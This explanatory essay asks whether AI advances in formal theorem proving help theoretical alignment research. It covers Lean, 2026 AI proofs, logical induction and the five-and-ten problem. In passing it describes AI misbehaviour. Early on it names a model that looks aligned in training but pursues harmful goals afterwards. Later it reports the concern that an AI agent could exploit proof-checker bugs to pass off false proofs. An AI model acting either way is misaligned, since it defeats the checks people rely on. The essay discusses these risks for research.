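# Whether AI progress in formal mathematics helps theoretical alignment research

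## What is theoretical alignment research, and where do proofs come into it?

Theoretical alignment research uses definitions, theorems and conceptual argument to work out how to make an AI system do what people intend. In experimental AI safety, by contrast, researchers train models, test them and study their internals. The theoretical work looks like mathematics or theoretical computer science, except that much of it consists of long arguments about which definitions to use.

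In a talk to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Nayebi (2025) split the alignment problem into two questions: how to get AI systems to act in accordance with our values, and what those values should be. Most of the mathematics concerns the first. Developers run a simple update rule millions of times over billions of parameters until a modern system scores well on its training data, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. AISI's *Learning Theory* explains that these data determine behaviour on only a small fraction of possible inputs, and that infinitely many functions agree on those inputs but differ everywhere else. So a model can do well in training and act unsafely in a new setting. In the worst case, it behaves just like an aligned model throughout training and pursues harmful goals afterwards.

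Testing helps with this, but it covers only a sample of inputs, and only on systems that exist. The researcher Alex Altair (2025) writes in *Agent foundations* that nobody can run experiments on very powerful agents, because there are none, and building one to see what happens would be too dangerous. Theorems are attractive because they cover every case that meets their assumptions, including cases nobody has built. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, another part of the institute's research agenda, says that high-assurance alignment will need formal guarantees as well as observation. Few such guarantees exist yet. Nayebi summarized current approaches as offering "hardly any", except in particular settings with strong assumptions.

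### The main lines of work

Researchers in agent foundations look for mathematical accounts of agency, goals, decisions, abstraction and self-reference. One question in Altair's *My research agenda in agent foundations* is how to tell whether a machine-learning system is, or contains, an optimizer or an agent. Altair calls the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers do not yet understand even the basic objects they study.

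Learning-theoretic work starts from the existing theory of machine learning, where a typical result bounds an agent's regret, meaning how much worse it does than if it had known its environment from the start. Vanessa Kosoy and others want such bounds for agents that could run on large computers, so that the proofs apply to real systems as well as to idealized predictors that no computer could run.

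Many useful claims about a neural network are too messy to prove, such as the claim that it will almost never produce some catastrophic output. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) leads work on heuristic arguments, which give reasoned estimates instead of proofs. A heuristic argument might, for instance, treat two quantities as independent until someone shows a link between them. Researchers hope to make these arguments precise enough for a machine to check, even where no person could follow them.

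Theorists of scalable oversight study how people, or weaker AI systems, can supervise systems whose work they could not judge without help. A leading proposal is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Theorists try to prove that honest play wins at equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy.

Many different settings of a neural network's parameters compute the same function. Singular learning theory studies how the shape of the set of good settings affects which solution training finds. Its central quantity, the local learning coefficient, roughly measures how complex the current solution is. Researchers hope to use it to detect distinct phases of training early enough to intervene.

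### Five stages of theoretical work

In all of these lines the work passes through the same stages, though rarely in tidy order.

1. An informal concern: someone worries, say, that a capable system might resist correction.
2. A candidate definition: a proposal for what "resist" or "correction" means in exact terms.
3. A formal statement: a precise claim about the defined objects, in the strict case written in a formal language, so that a program can tell whether a given proof establishes it.
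4. A proof or refutation of that claim.
5. A judgement of what the result says about real systems.

Accounts of ordinary mathematical research tend to have fewer steps. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) divides it into discovering patterns, proving theorems and constructing counterexamples. "Discovery" here combines the concern, the definition and the statement, and no step corresponds to the judgement at the end. Pure mathematicians can do without that judgement because, as Altair notes, a theorem doesn't have to match anything in the world. Alignment theorists need it because they are trying to understand something real by almost purely mathematical means. In Altair's account, they are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones.

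Alignment theorists often cite information theory as a case where all five stages went well. AISI, for example, suspects that formalizing some intuitive concepts in AI security could make intractable problems tractable, as entropy did for communication.

By the late 1940s, telephone engineers had several new ways of sending signals, each of which traded bandwidth against noise, and they wanted a general theory to cover them. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) made this informal concern precise. It first set aside the meaning of messages as "irrelevant to the engineering problem" and focused on the set of messages the sender could have chosen, since the equipment has to handle any of them. The amount of information then depends on how much choice, or uncertainty, there was in selecting the message.

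For the definition, Shannon asked three things of any measure of uncertainty. It should vary continuously with the probabilities. When all outcomes are equally likely, it should grow with their number. And if one choice breaks down into two successive choices, the total should be the weighted sum of the parts. Only one formula satisfies all three, up to the choice of unit:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

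Here the p's are the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and H, which Shannon called the entropy, is measured in bits. Take a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3, or 1.75 bits per letter. A fixed-length code uses two binary digits for every letter. Shannon's code writes A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111, and averages exactly 1.75 binary digits per letter.

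Without the definition, nobody could ask precisely whether a cleverer code would do better. Shannon proved that if a source has entropy H bits per symbol and a noiseless channel can carry C bits per second, then some code transmits at a rate as close as you like to C/H symbols per second, and no code exceeds that rate. The proof of the first half gives short codes to probable messages and long codes to improbable ones, and shows that the average number of bits per symbol approaches H as the messages get longer. The second half follows because any code that the receiver can undo preserves the entropy of the source, and the channel cannot carry more than C. Shannon's statement of the theorem is formal by the standards of a journal, but it isn't written in a form that a computer could check.

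Shannon wrote that the uniqueness theorem, which derives the definition from the three requirements, was "in no way necessary", and that the "real justification of these definitions" would "reside in their implications." Proving those implications was therefore a test of the definition. This is one way that skill at proving could help researchers judge definitions as well as prove theorems.

The noisy channel shows how a definition can go wrong. Suppose a source sends 1,000 binary digits per second, zeros and ones equally often, and noise flips one in a hundred. Shannon wrote that the first impulse is to measure the information that gets through by subtracting the errors, which gives 990 bits per second. But if the noise is so strong that the received digits are unrelated to the sent ones, half of them still match by chance. The same rule then gives 500 bits per second, even though the receiver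 would do equally well by flipping a coin. The rule fails because the receiver does not know *which* digits are wrong. Shannon instead subtracted the uncertainty about the message that remains after reception. That is about 81 bits per second in the first case, which leaves 919, and 1,000 in the second, which leaves zero.

The arithmetic behind 990 was correct, and someone could have proved many true theorems about the share of digits that arrive intact. But a thought experiment about what the number was for exposed the mistake.

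Shannon's theorems assume a source whose statistics stay stable over time, and codes near the limit generally need long delays. For noisy channels, Shannon proved that good codes exist by averaging over a large family of codes, without constructing a good one, so engineers knew what was possible but still had to work out how to do it. The theory also doesn't address whether a message is true or makes sense. Weaver notes in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction* that a message heavy with meaning and a piece of pure nonsense can be exactly equivalent as information. These limitations didn't matter to telephone companies. *How theory can help AI safety*, an essay by agent foundations researchers, explains that nobody needed to build separate lines for text, audio and video, because every medium reduces to a bit rate.

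People disagree about whether alignment has a concept like entropy to be found. An anonymous commenter on Altair's post objected that people remember the elegant theories that turned out to fit the world and forget the far larger number that did not, and that computation, Altair's favourite comparison, may be unique in how neatly it formalizes. The commenter argued that only experiments separate good models from those that only look good. Another commenter, aysja, replied with a list of concepts that began with first-principles thinking, including information theory and Turing machines, and added that most experiments lead nowhere too.

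The objection seems strongest at the last stage. Shannon could put the known symbols and timings of existing telegraphs and teletypes straight into the formulas. A theorist of very capable agents has no such equipment, though today's AI models and human beings are at least partial stand-ins. Some of the results that would matter most also do not exist. *How theory can help AI safety* gives the example of an AI agent that roughly maximizes a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) that matches human values imperfectly. The open question is how good or bad the future is likely to be in the limit. Many researchers' beliefs about AI risk depend on the answer, but the essay concedes that theorem-level support for any answer is "entirely absent".

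### What a proof assistant does

Of the five stages, proof is the one whose result a computer can check. The software that does so is a proof assistant, and the one that matters most here is Lean, which, according to Broekhoff (2025), Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013 and whose current version, Lean 4, came out officially in 2023. This is a complete theorem in Lean:

```lean
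theorem sum_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a :=
  Nat.add_comm a b
```

The first line is the formal statement. The word `theorem` marks a claim, and `sum_swap` is a made-up name for it. The part in brackets declares `a` and `b` as arbitrary natural numbers. The colon after the brackets introduces the claim that their sum is the same in either order, and `:=` separates the claim from its proof.

The second line proves the theorem by citing a fact already proved in Lean, `Nat.add_comm`. In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof is an expression of that type, much as 3 is an expression of the type "natural number". `Nat.add_comm` acts as a function that takes two numbers and returns a proof that their sum is the same in either order. To check the theorem, Lean works out the type of the second line and compares it with the claim in the first. If the second line cited the corresponding fact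 about multiplication instead, the types would not match, and Lean would report an error.

People seldom write long proofs in this raw form. They write commands called tactics, which construct the expression for them. To prove `1 + 1 = 2`, for instance, they can write `by rfl`, and Lean computes both sides and finds them equal. Tactics and the AI systems that now write them can be elaborate, but neither has to be trustworthy, because a small program called the kernel checks the finished expression. Users in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), a record of Lean's discussion forum, describe the kernel as a type checker of a couple of thousand lines of C++, and say that others can substitute their own kernels to see whether they all agree. *What is the kernel?* explains that keeping the kernel small and its language minimal leaves less to trust.

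Mathlib, Lean's shared library, supplies definitions and theorems from across mathematics, and a new proof can use any of them, as `sum_swap` uses the commutativity of addition. When the library lacks a concept, someone has to define it before Lean can check any claim about it. For much of alignment theory, writing these definitions is the hard part.

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports, as The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains. A separate command lists the axioms the theorem depends on. Three are standard and harmless, and an extra one appears if the proof or anything it relies on has a gap. The manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and the kernel checks only the proof. If Shannon had kept the definition that gave 990 bits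 per second and written it in Lean, the kernel would have accepted a valid proof of any theorem about it.

AI systems have recently become much better at the fourth stage, proving or refuting statements. The question is how much that helps with the other four stages: choosing the concern that matters, finding a definition that captures it, writing a statement that matches what its author meant, and judging what the result implies for a real system.

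## How good has AI become at proving theorems?

By December 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, including one that Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859. Outsiders have checked some of the proofs by computer. For others, the only evidence is the word of the company whose model produced them, and at least one proof is still secret.

### How a prover learns

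In reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts at a task, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The hard part is often deciding which attempts succeeded. To judge essays or advice, developers need either people, who are slow and expensive and may prefer a persuasive answer to a correct one, or a model that imitates them. To check a proof in Lean, developers only have to run the kernel, which accepts or rejects the proof however confident the surrounding text sounds. Formal proof therefore offers a checkable reward, a training signal that a program can compute without human judgement.

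Lean also gives feedback on unfinished proofs. To show that the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2, for example, a prover can try the tactic `induction`, which replaces the goal with two smaller ones, the formula for n = 0 and the formula for n + 1 assuming it holds for n. Lean then displays what remains to be proved, and returns an error if a tactic doesn't apply. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup, in which a language model reads the current goals and proposes tactics, while the proof assistant tracks the goals and checks the finished proof. A prover can explore partial proofs much as a chess program explores moves, and learn from the attempts that end in an accepted proof.

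Provers also need problems to practise on, and people have written far fewer of these in Lean than in ordinary mathematical language. To make up the shortage when training AlphaProof, the system that brought provers to olympiad level in 2024, Google DeepMind used a language model to translate a large stock of ordinary problems into Lean, a process called autoformalization. AlphaProof then searched for a proof or disproof of each statement. Whenever Lean accepted one, training made AlphaProof more likely to take the steps that led to it. By learning from easier statements, it gradually became able to prove harder ones.

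Bad translations did little damage to this kind of training. When the language model mistranslated a problem, it usually still produced a definite claim, and AlphaProof could learn from proving or disproving it. But the same error would make the result useless to anyone who wanted an answer to the original question.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, AlphaProof handled the algebra, number theory and combinatorics in Lean, and a companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled the geometry. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, the equivalent of a silver medal. Jiang and colleagues note that experts had first translated the problems into formal language.

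A year later, general language models took the lead. OpenAI says in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that one of its general-purpose reasoning models scored 35 points at the 2025 olympiad, enough for gold. An advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think also reached gold level. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was using Lean mainly as a final step. A general model found an argument, people and the model wrote it up, and the model then translated it into Lean so that the kernel could check it. For larger problems, companies had groups of AI agents work together.

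### From contests to research

Olympiad problems have known answers, so success on them did not show whether AI could do research. FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems from the research organization Epoch AI, is a closer test of that ability. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best score on Tier 4, the benchmark's top level, was about 5% at the launch in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch corrected the problem set in between, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but no correction could explain a gap that wide. However, FrontierMath scores final answers, and as Jiang and colleagues point out, better answers do not by themselves show that a model can write a valid formal proof.

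A group of mathematicians set up a more controlled test in February 2026. According to Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*, they were concerned that language models sometimes presented forgotten proofs from the literature as their own. People at the companies that make the models had also written almost all the papers about using them, which Daniel Spielman of Yale University, one of the organizers, said "comes across as a bit of an advertisement."

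First Proof tested AI on ten problems that eleven mathematicians had come across in their own unpublished research. Most were lemmas, small theorems used to prove a larger one. The organizers posted their own proofs in encrypted form and gave everyone about a week to try the problems before releasing the key, so no model could have been trained on the answers.

OpenAI entered a model that it was still training. After hearing from experts, the company said that at least five of the model's ten proofs had a high chance of being correct. It had also believed the proof of the second problem was correct, but withdrew that claim after the official commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, asked it to expand some proofs after experts commented, and chosen the best of several attempts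 on some problems. Quanta Magazine reports in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* that, across all entrants, AI models solved over half the problems, with varying degrees of autonomy.

James Lee, a researcher at OpenAI, said the in-house model improved during the week. It solved two problems at first and, by OpenAI's estimate, at least three more as training continued. Nobody outside the company could use it. Several later results also came from systems unavailable to outsiders, namely internal versions of Astra and of Anthropic's Claude. In 2026, the systems that produced the most publicized results were generally stronger than anything an alignment theorist could run.

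### May to October 2026

AI first solved a famous open problem in May. Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. An unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample while the company was testing it on open problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five later papers as building on this work or inspired by it. In one of them, Bloom, Sawin, Schildkraut and Zhelezov disprove, for the real numbers, another well-known conjecture, that a finite set of numbers must produce either many different sums or many different products. If OpenAI is right about the connection, human mathematicians used an idea from an AI proof to settle a separate question within months.

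The ten advances followed in August, from an internal version of Astra. OpenAI says that no one had made progress on any of the problems' main results for at least a decade. Some are in pure mathematics, such as the existence of "non-sofic" groups, a central open question about infinite groups. Others are in theoretical computer science, which also supplies many of alignment theory's methods. One of these concerns games in which two players cooperate without communicating. The new theorem shows that if they cannot win a single round with certainty, their chance of winning many rounds played at once shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, even if they share quantum resources.

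OpenAI estimates that finding all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at its public prices, or $200 each on average. Others can check the Lean certificate it provides for each argument, but the cost is the company's own figure. The average also excludes the cost of trying problems that the model failed to solve. OpenAI describes the ten as a selection and does not say how many such failures there were.

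On 8 September OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a form of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The equations describe how fluids move, and the question is whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI's result allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. The company released a Lean proof, but outside researchers led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later found that it does not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution.

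The argument over credit was angrier. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted related results on the same day. According to Hindustan Times, Buckmaster alleged that an OpenAI researcher had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author, and the researcher called the allegations "false and inflammatory". In November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

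In early October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts at once (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). Understanding AI counts 706 significant results and reports that mathematicians now call the event "The Drop". Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, and their results remain the company's claims until someone checks them.

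Three more claims followed on 26 October, and here too the evidence varies:

- **Kakeya conjecture.** This concerns how little space a set can occupy if a thin needle can point in every direction inside it. Mathematicians had proved it in up to three dimensions, and OpenAI says its proof covers any number. The company released the proof for experts to study.
- **Exponential Time Hypothesis.** Computer scientists had long assumed that certain logic problems take exponentially long to solve in the worst case. OpenAI says its model disproved this, and released that argument too. Results that took the hypothesis as a premise would lose their support.
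- **Yang–Mills theory.** Physicists use this theory to describe the forces between elementary particles, but nobody had shown that it rests on sound mathematics. OpenAI says its model has proved that the theory exists in the mathematical sense, which is part of another Millennium problem. It has not published the 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists is holding it until they are convinced that it is correct.

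Hindustan Times reported that many mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting that week criticized the companies for publishing barely readable papers and withholding details of new results. They worried that this would let errors through and create an illusion of progress. Nobody outside the committee can test the Yang–Mills claim, for example.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function starts as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on, and mathematicians extend it to every complex number s except 1. The function equals zero at the negative even integers, and Riemann's hypothesis is that every other zero has real part exactly 1/2. The zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed, and if the hypothesis holds, the primes stay close to their expected frequency. The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that people have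 proved hundreds of theorems of the form "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...".

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had found a new result about the zeta function in the attempt. Scientific American's article on that result, *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, judged the hypothesis "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago." On 20 November, Alpöge posted a four-page note and a proof in Lean on his website. He wrote that he had found the proof with Claude, and that the method also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which covers a family of similar functions. The work took six weeks, according to a BBC report cited in Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*.

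According to Hindustan Times's summary of Alpöge's account, the work started from a proof that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, whose objects behave like whole numbers in many ways. His argument relies on a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he had the idea of using a series of transformations instead, and that Claude determined how many the argument needs. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and writes that near the end it "far outpaced me". In a footnote, he says he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them, drawn from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

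A person chose the approach and supplied an important idea, and the AI system did much of the rest. This division of credit depends on an Anthropic employee's account, and the announcement came in the week of the company's stock market debut. But anyone with enough computing power can independently check whether the proof is correct using the Lean files.

There is a great deal to check. The proof runs to about 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code that people have ever written, according to Understanding AI. The claim at the end of it takes two lines, which were already in Mathlib:

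```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0) (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, the statement is that every complex number `s` where the zeta function is zero has real part 1/2, unless `s` is a negative even integer or 1. The definition excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere and so uses a placeholder.

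The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and the proof are correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library, endorsed the certificate. The certificate rests on four checks. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers, including Lean's kernel, accepted the proof. The certificate does not mention the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

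Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, logged his own checks publicly in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two kernels written independently by other people also accepted the full proof.

The extra kernels guard against an error in Lean itself. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026. Some people feared that an AI agent might exploit a bug to pass off a false proof, although Breitner had not seen one try this without being told to. He therefore built con-leche, a checker with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. It was among the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof. A mistake now seems very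 unlikely, since it would have to get past all of these programs.

As of early December 2026, no journal had published a complete human-readable account of the proof. Alpöge says he intends to understand the argument and write it up properly, and he expects others to simplify it soon. One team has already compressed the code to about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original, according to *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026). Mathematicians are also reading a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and released on the same day, but it still has gaps.

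The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award its prize. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, and its president, Martin Bridson, told BBC News that they date from "a pre-AI era". *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who was "super excited" by the solution but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI. Maynard noted that nobody yet fully understands the proof. Mathematicians had hoped that a proof would bring new ideas they could use elsewhere, but Understanding AI reports that this one is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet whether it does.

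### Failures and limits

Companies and researchers mostly publish their successes, so a list of solved problems is weak evidence of how often AI fails. In an Epoch AI run with a fixed budget, AI attempted 68 of the many problems that Erdős left behind and solved 2. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, told Quanta Magazine that models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures."

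Tao had helped produce one of the few complete tallies. In 2025 he and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other 8. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that an expert might have matched any one of the results in a few months, but that the team were not experts in many of the fields and needed only a day or two for each. However, AlphaEvolve was searching for better constructions, and it is usually possible to measure whether a construction has improved, while a single wrong step in a proof can invalidate everything after it.

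Ernest Ryu ran into that difficulty in October 2025, when he used ChatGPT to work on whether a popular method for finding the lowest point of a function always converges, a question that had been open for 42 years. ChatGPT "kept giving me incorrect proofs", he told Quanta Magazine, but many of them contained correct and useful steps before the error. Ryu checked each attempt, kept the good parts and fed them back. After about 12 hours of work over three days he had a proof of a simplified case, and a few days later he had the full result. Lean's kernel does this checking for proofs written in Lean, but a person still has to do it when nobody has written the problem in Lean.

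The search for elliptic curves of high rank shows a different limit. An elliptic curve has an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank measures how many independent families of fractional solutions it has. High ranks are very rare. Quanta Magazine, in *Transformation*, reported on 19 November 2026 that AI had helped to raise the record from 29 to 32 since August, after people searched roughly ten billion billion curves. But all the new curves came from a technique that Noam Elkies of Harvard University discovered in 2006. Nobody knows whether there is a highest possible rank. Blair Butler of the University of Sydney, who helped to find one of the record curves, said an answer would seem to need "some kind of genuine new idea", and his collaborator Lewis Combes saw no sign that any person or computer had one.

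Alpöge announced the Riemann proof the next day. Expert forecasters had put the chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year at 10%, and Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. The limits Quanta described are real, but they tell us little about what AI will be able to do a year from now.

In nearly all of these results, people posed the problem in terms that mathematicians had already settled. Erdős's question about unit distances can be stated using only points and lengths, and the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib before Claude attempted it. Google DeepMind has started a catalogue of open conjectures written in Lean, according to the Lean FRO. There are a few partial exceptions, such as Claude's August result, which nobody had asked for. AlphaEvolve also led five mathematicians to a pattern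 that had gone unnoticed for 50 years, while they were looking for something else. The mathematicians recognized the pattern themselves by studying the program that AlphaEvolve had written.

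## Why is alignment theory often stuck before there is a theorem to prove?

Unlike Erdős, alignment theorists often can't state their questions precisely. They may want an AI agent to accept correction, or to judge sensibly what would happen if it acted differently, but they have no agreed mathematical definitions of "accept correction" or "would happen if". A prover has nothing to work on until someone supplies those definitions.

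People raised this problem when provers were still weak. Early in 2022 OpenAI reported a prover that solved 41.2% of miniF2F, a collection of high-school olympiad problems, up from a previous best of 29.3%. In the discussion *OpenAI solves some formal math olympiad problems* on the forum LessWrong, one participant hoped that this kind of AI might produce the mathematics for solving alignment before becoming general. A sceptic answered that the core difficulty seemed to be "more in producing definitions and statements of theorems, than in proving theorems", and a proof assistant would not help with it.

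Provers have improved enormously since then, but the complaint has hardly changed. In 2026 an academic mathematician started a LessWrong thread, *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, about colleagues who feared for their jobs, and the discussion turned to whether mathematicians could work on alignment. One participant recalled that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit behind much of the early work in agent foundations, had tried to interest mathematicians in alignment around 2012 to 2014. MIRI described alignment as more a mathematical problem than a programming one, and tried to divide it into pieces that mathematicians would enjoy. It later mostly gave up on solving its technical agenda in time.

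Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, replied that he didn't think you could feasibly "point people at the parts of the problem that matter". Another commenter judged many of the problems "either ill-defined or too hard to be tractable", and said that whole areas were ill-defined, such as decision theory and embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they act on. Someone who said they were a working mathematician and occasionally looked at these problems felt the same way.

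These are the impressions of a few people who chose to comment. Others in the same thread named research agendas where they thought mathematicians could start immediately. Two cases from agent foundations better illustrate what it means to lack a definition. In one of them, researchers eventually found the missing definition.

### Logical uncertainty

Suppose you wonder whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The digit isn't random, and you could compute it, but you haven't, so you are uncertain about a matter of logic. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why the standard rules of probability can't handle this kind of uncertainty. If one claim implies another, the rules require you to give the second at least as much probability as the first. In logic, every claim implies every mathematical truth, so if the digit is in fact a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies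 that it is. You would then have to be as sure of the digit as you are that 1 + 1 = 2. Only someone who already knew every consequence of their beliefs could obey the rules.

Philosophers and statisticians had known about this since at least 1950. One early proposal was to suspend the rule until someone has proved the implication. But that leaves open what probabilities to assign in the meantime, which was the original question. Others wrote down properties that good reasoning ought to have. For example, if a reasoner gives many claims a 30% probability, about 30% of them should turn out true. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen such properties from the literature. They considered it a major obstacle that nobody knew "what would count as a satisfactory solution".

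Garrabrant and colleagues started from a classic argument about betting. If your probabilities break the standard rules, a bookmaker can sell you a set of bets that lose money however things turn out. Avoiding such losses is far too strict a test for beliefs about logic, because a bookmaker who knows a single theorem that you don't can take your money. They weakened the test by limiting how much the bookmaker can compute.

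The definition describes a market that sets a daily price between $0 and $1 for each sentence of a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so you can read a price of 75 cents as a probability of 75%. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems. By day n, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Traders place orders to buy and sell based on the prices so far. A trader must compute its orders in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and the orders must vary continuously with the prices. Roughly, a trader exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited.

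The logical induction criterion is then one sentence long: no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

For example, suppose a program prints a single number, and the market prices both "it prints 0" and "it prints 1" at 70 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.40 and will never have to pay out more than $1. If the market makes the same mistake on an endless series of such programs, the trader's profits grow without limit. So a market that meets the criterion has to stop making the mistake, even for programs that would take far too long to run.

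Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to have only two of the seventeen properties: it should be computable, and efficient traders should not be able to exploit it. They then proved that ten more follow. The market's prices become logically consistent in the limit. It learns to give about 10% to the claim that a far-off digit of π is a 7, if there is no quick way to predict the digits. It also learns what its own prices are, and to give more weight to its future prices than to its present ones. Some of these properties had been on philosophers' lists for half a century. The appendices, which contain most of the proofs, take up about fifty pages.

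The algorithm is far too slow to use, most of the guarantees apply only in the very long run, and a reasoner of this kind can't choose which questions to think about. No definition could have satisfied the whole list, either. One item required a reasoner who has seen every instance of a general claim to become certain of the claim, and no computable method can do this while also becoming consistent in the limit. Impossibility proofs like this one helped the search for a definition by eliminating candidates. An earlier one, by Sawin and Demski in 2013, showed that an attractive proposal has no computable approximation.

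A modern prover might have found the impossibility results quickly, and it could have written much of the appendix. But it probably couldn't have given anyone in 2015 the criterion, because there was no statement to prove until somebody thought of limiting the bookmaker.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should obviously take the $10. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of their environment, uses this choice to show how little anyone understands what "would happen if" means.

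Someone playing a video game is outside it and can treat the screen as a function of the buttons they press, but an agent in the real world also has to reason about itself. If it knows its own source code, it may be able to work out that it will take the $10. To compare its options, it has to ask what would have happened if that same program had produced a different output. This is a logical counterfactual, a question about what would be true if some mathematical fact were different. Standard logic gives a useless answer because a contradiction implies everything. Mathematicians handle such questions better. Asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, a mathematician might say that there would be non-modular elliptic curves, an example that Garrabrant and colleagues give, but wouldn't conclude that every statement would be true.

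An obvious first attempt is to replace "would happen if" with an implication that the agent can prove. In outline, the agent A and its universe U look like this:

```text
U():  return A()

A():  search for proofs, for a very long time
      if a proof shows, for some x greater than y, that
          A() = 5 implies U() = x, and A() = 10 implies U() = y,
          return 5
      otherwise return 10
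```

The agent A() chooses $5 or $10, and the universe U() pays it that amount. The agent takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that the $5 is better. Surprisingly, such a proof exists. Let P be the claim "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof within reach of the search. The agent finds it, sees that 5 is more than 0, and returns 5.
2. The universe then returns 5 too, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not return 10, and in logic an "if" claim with a false premise counts as true.
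3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent has the source code, so it can go through steps 1 and 2 itself and prove this conditional.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P.
5. So P is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The problem arises at step 4, which is Löb's theorem. As an article in Inference explains, Löb showed that you can prove "if A is provable, then A" from the axioms of arithmetic only for sentences A that you can already prove. This is strange because, if the axioms are sound, whatever they prove is true, so you might expect to be able to prove the statement for every A.

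The proof of P is valid, and if someone wrote it in Lean, the kernel would accept it. P is also true, but it doesn't express what anyone meant by "taking the $10 would be worth nothing". P is true only because the agent rejects the $10, and the agent rejects the $10 because it has proved P.

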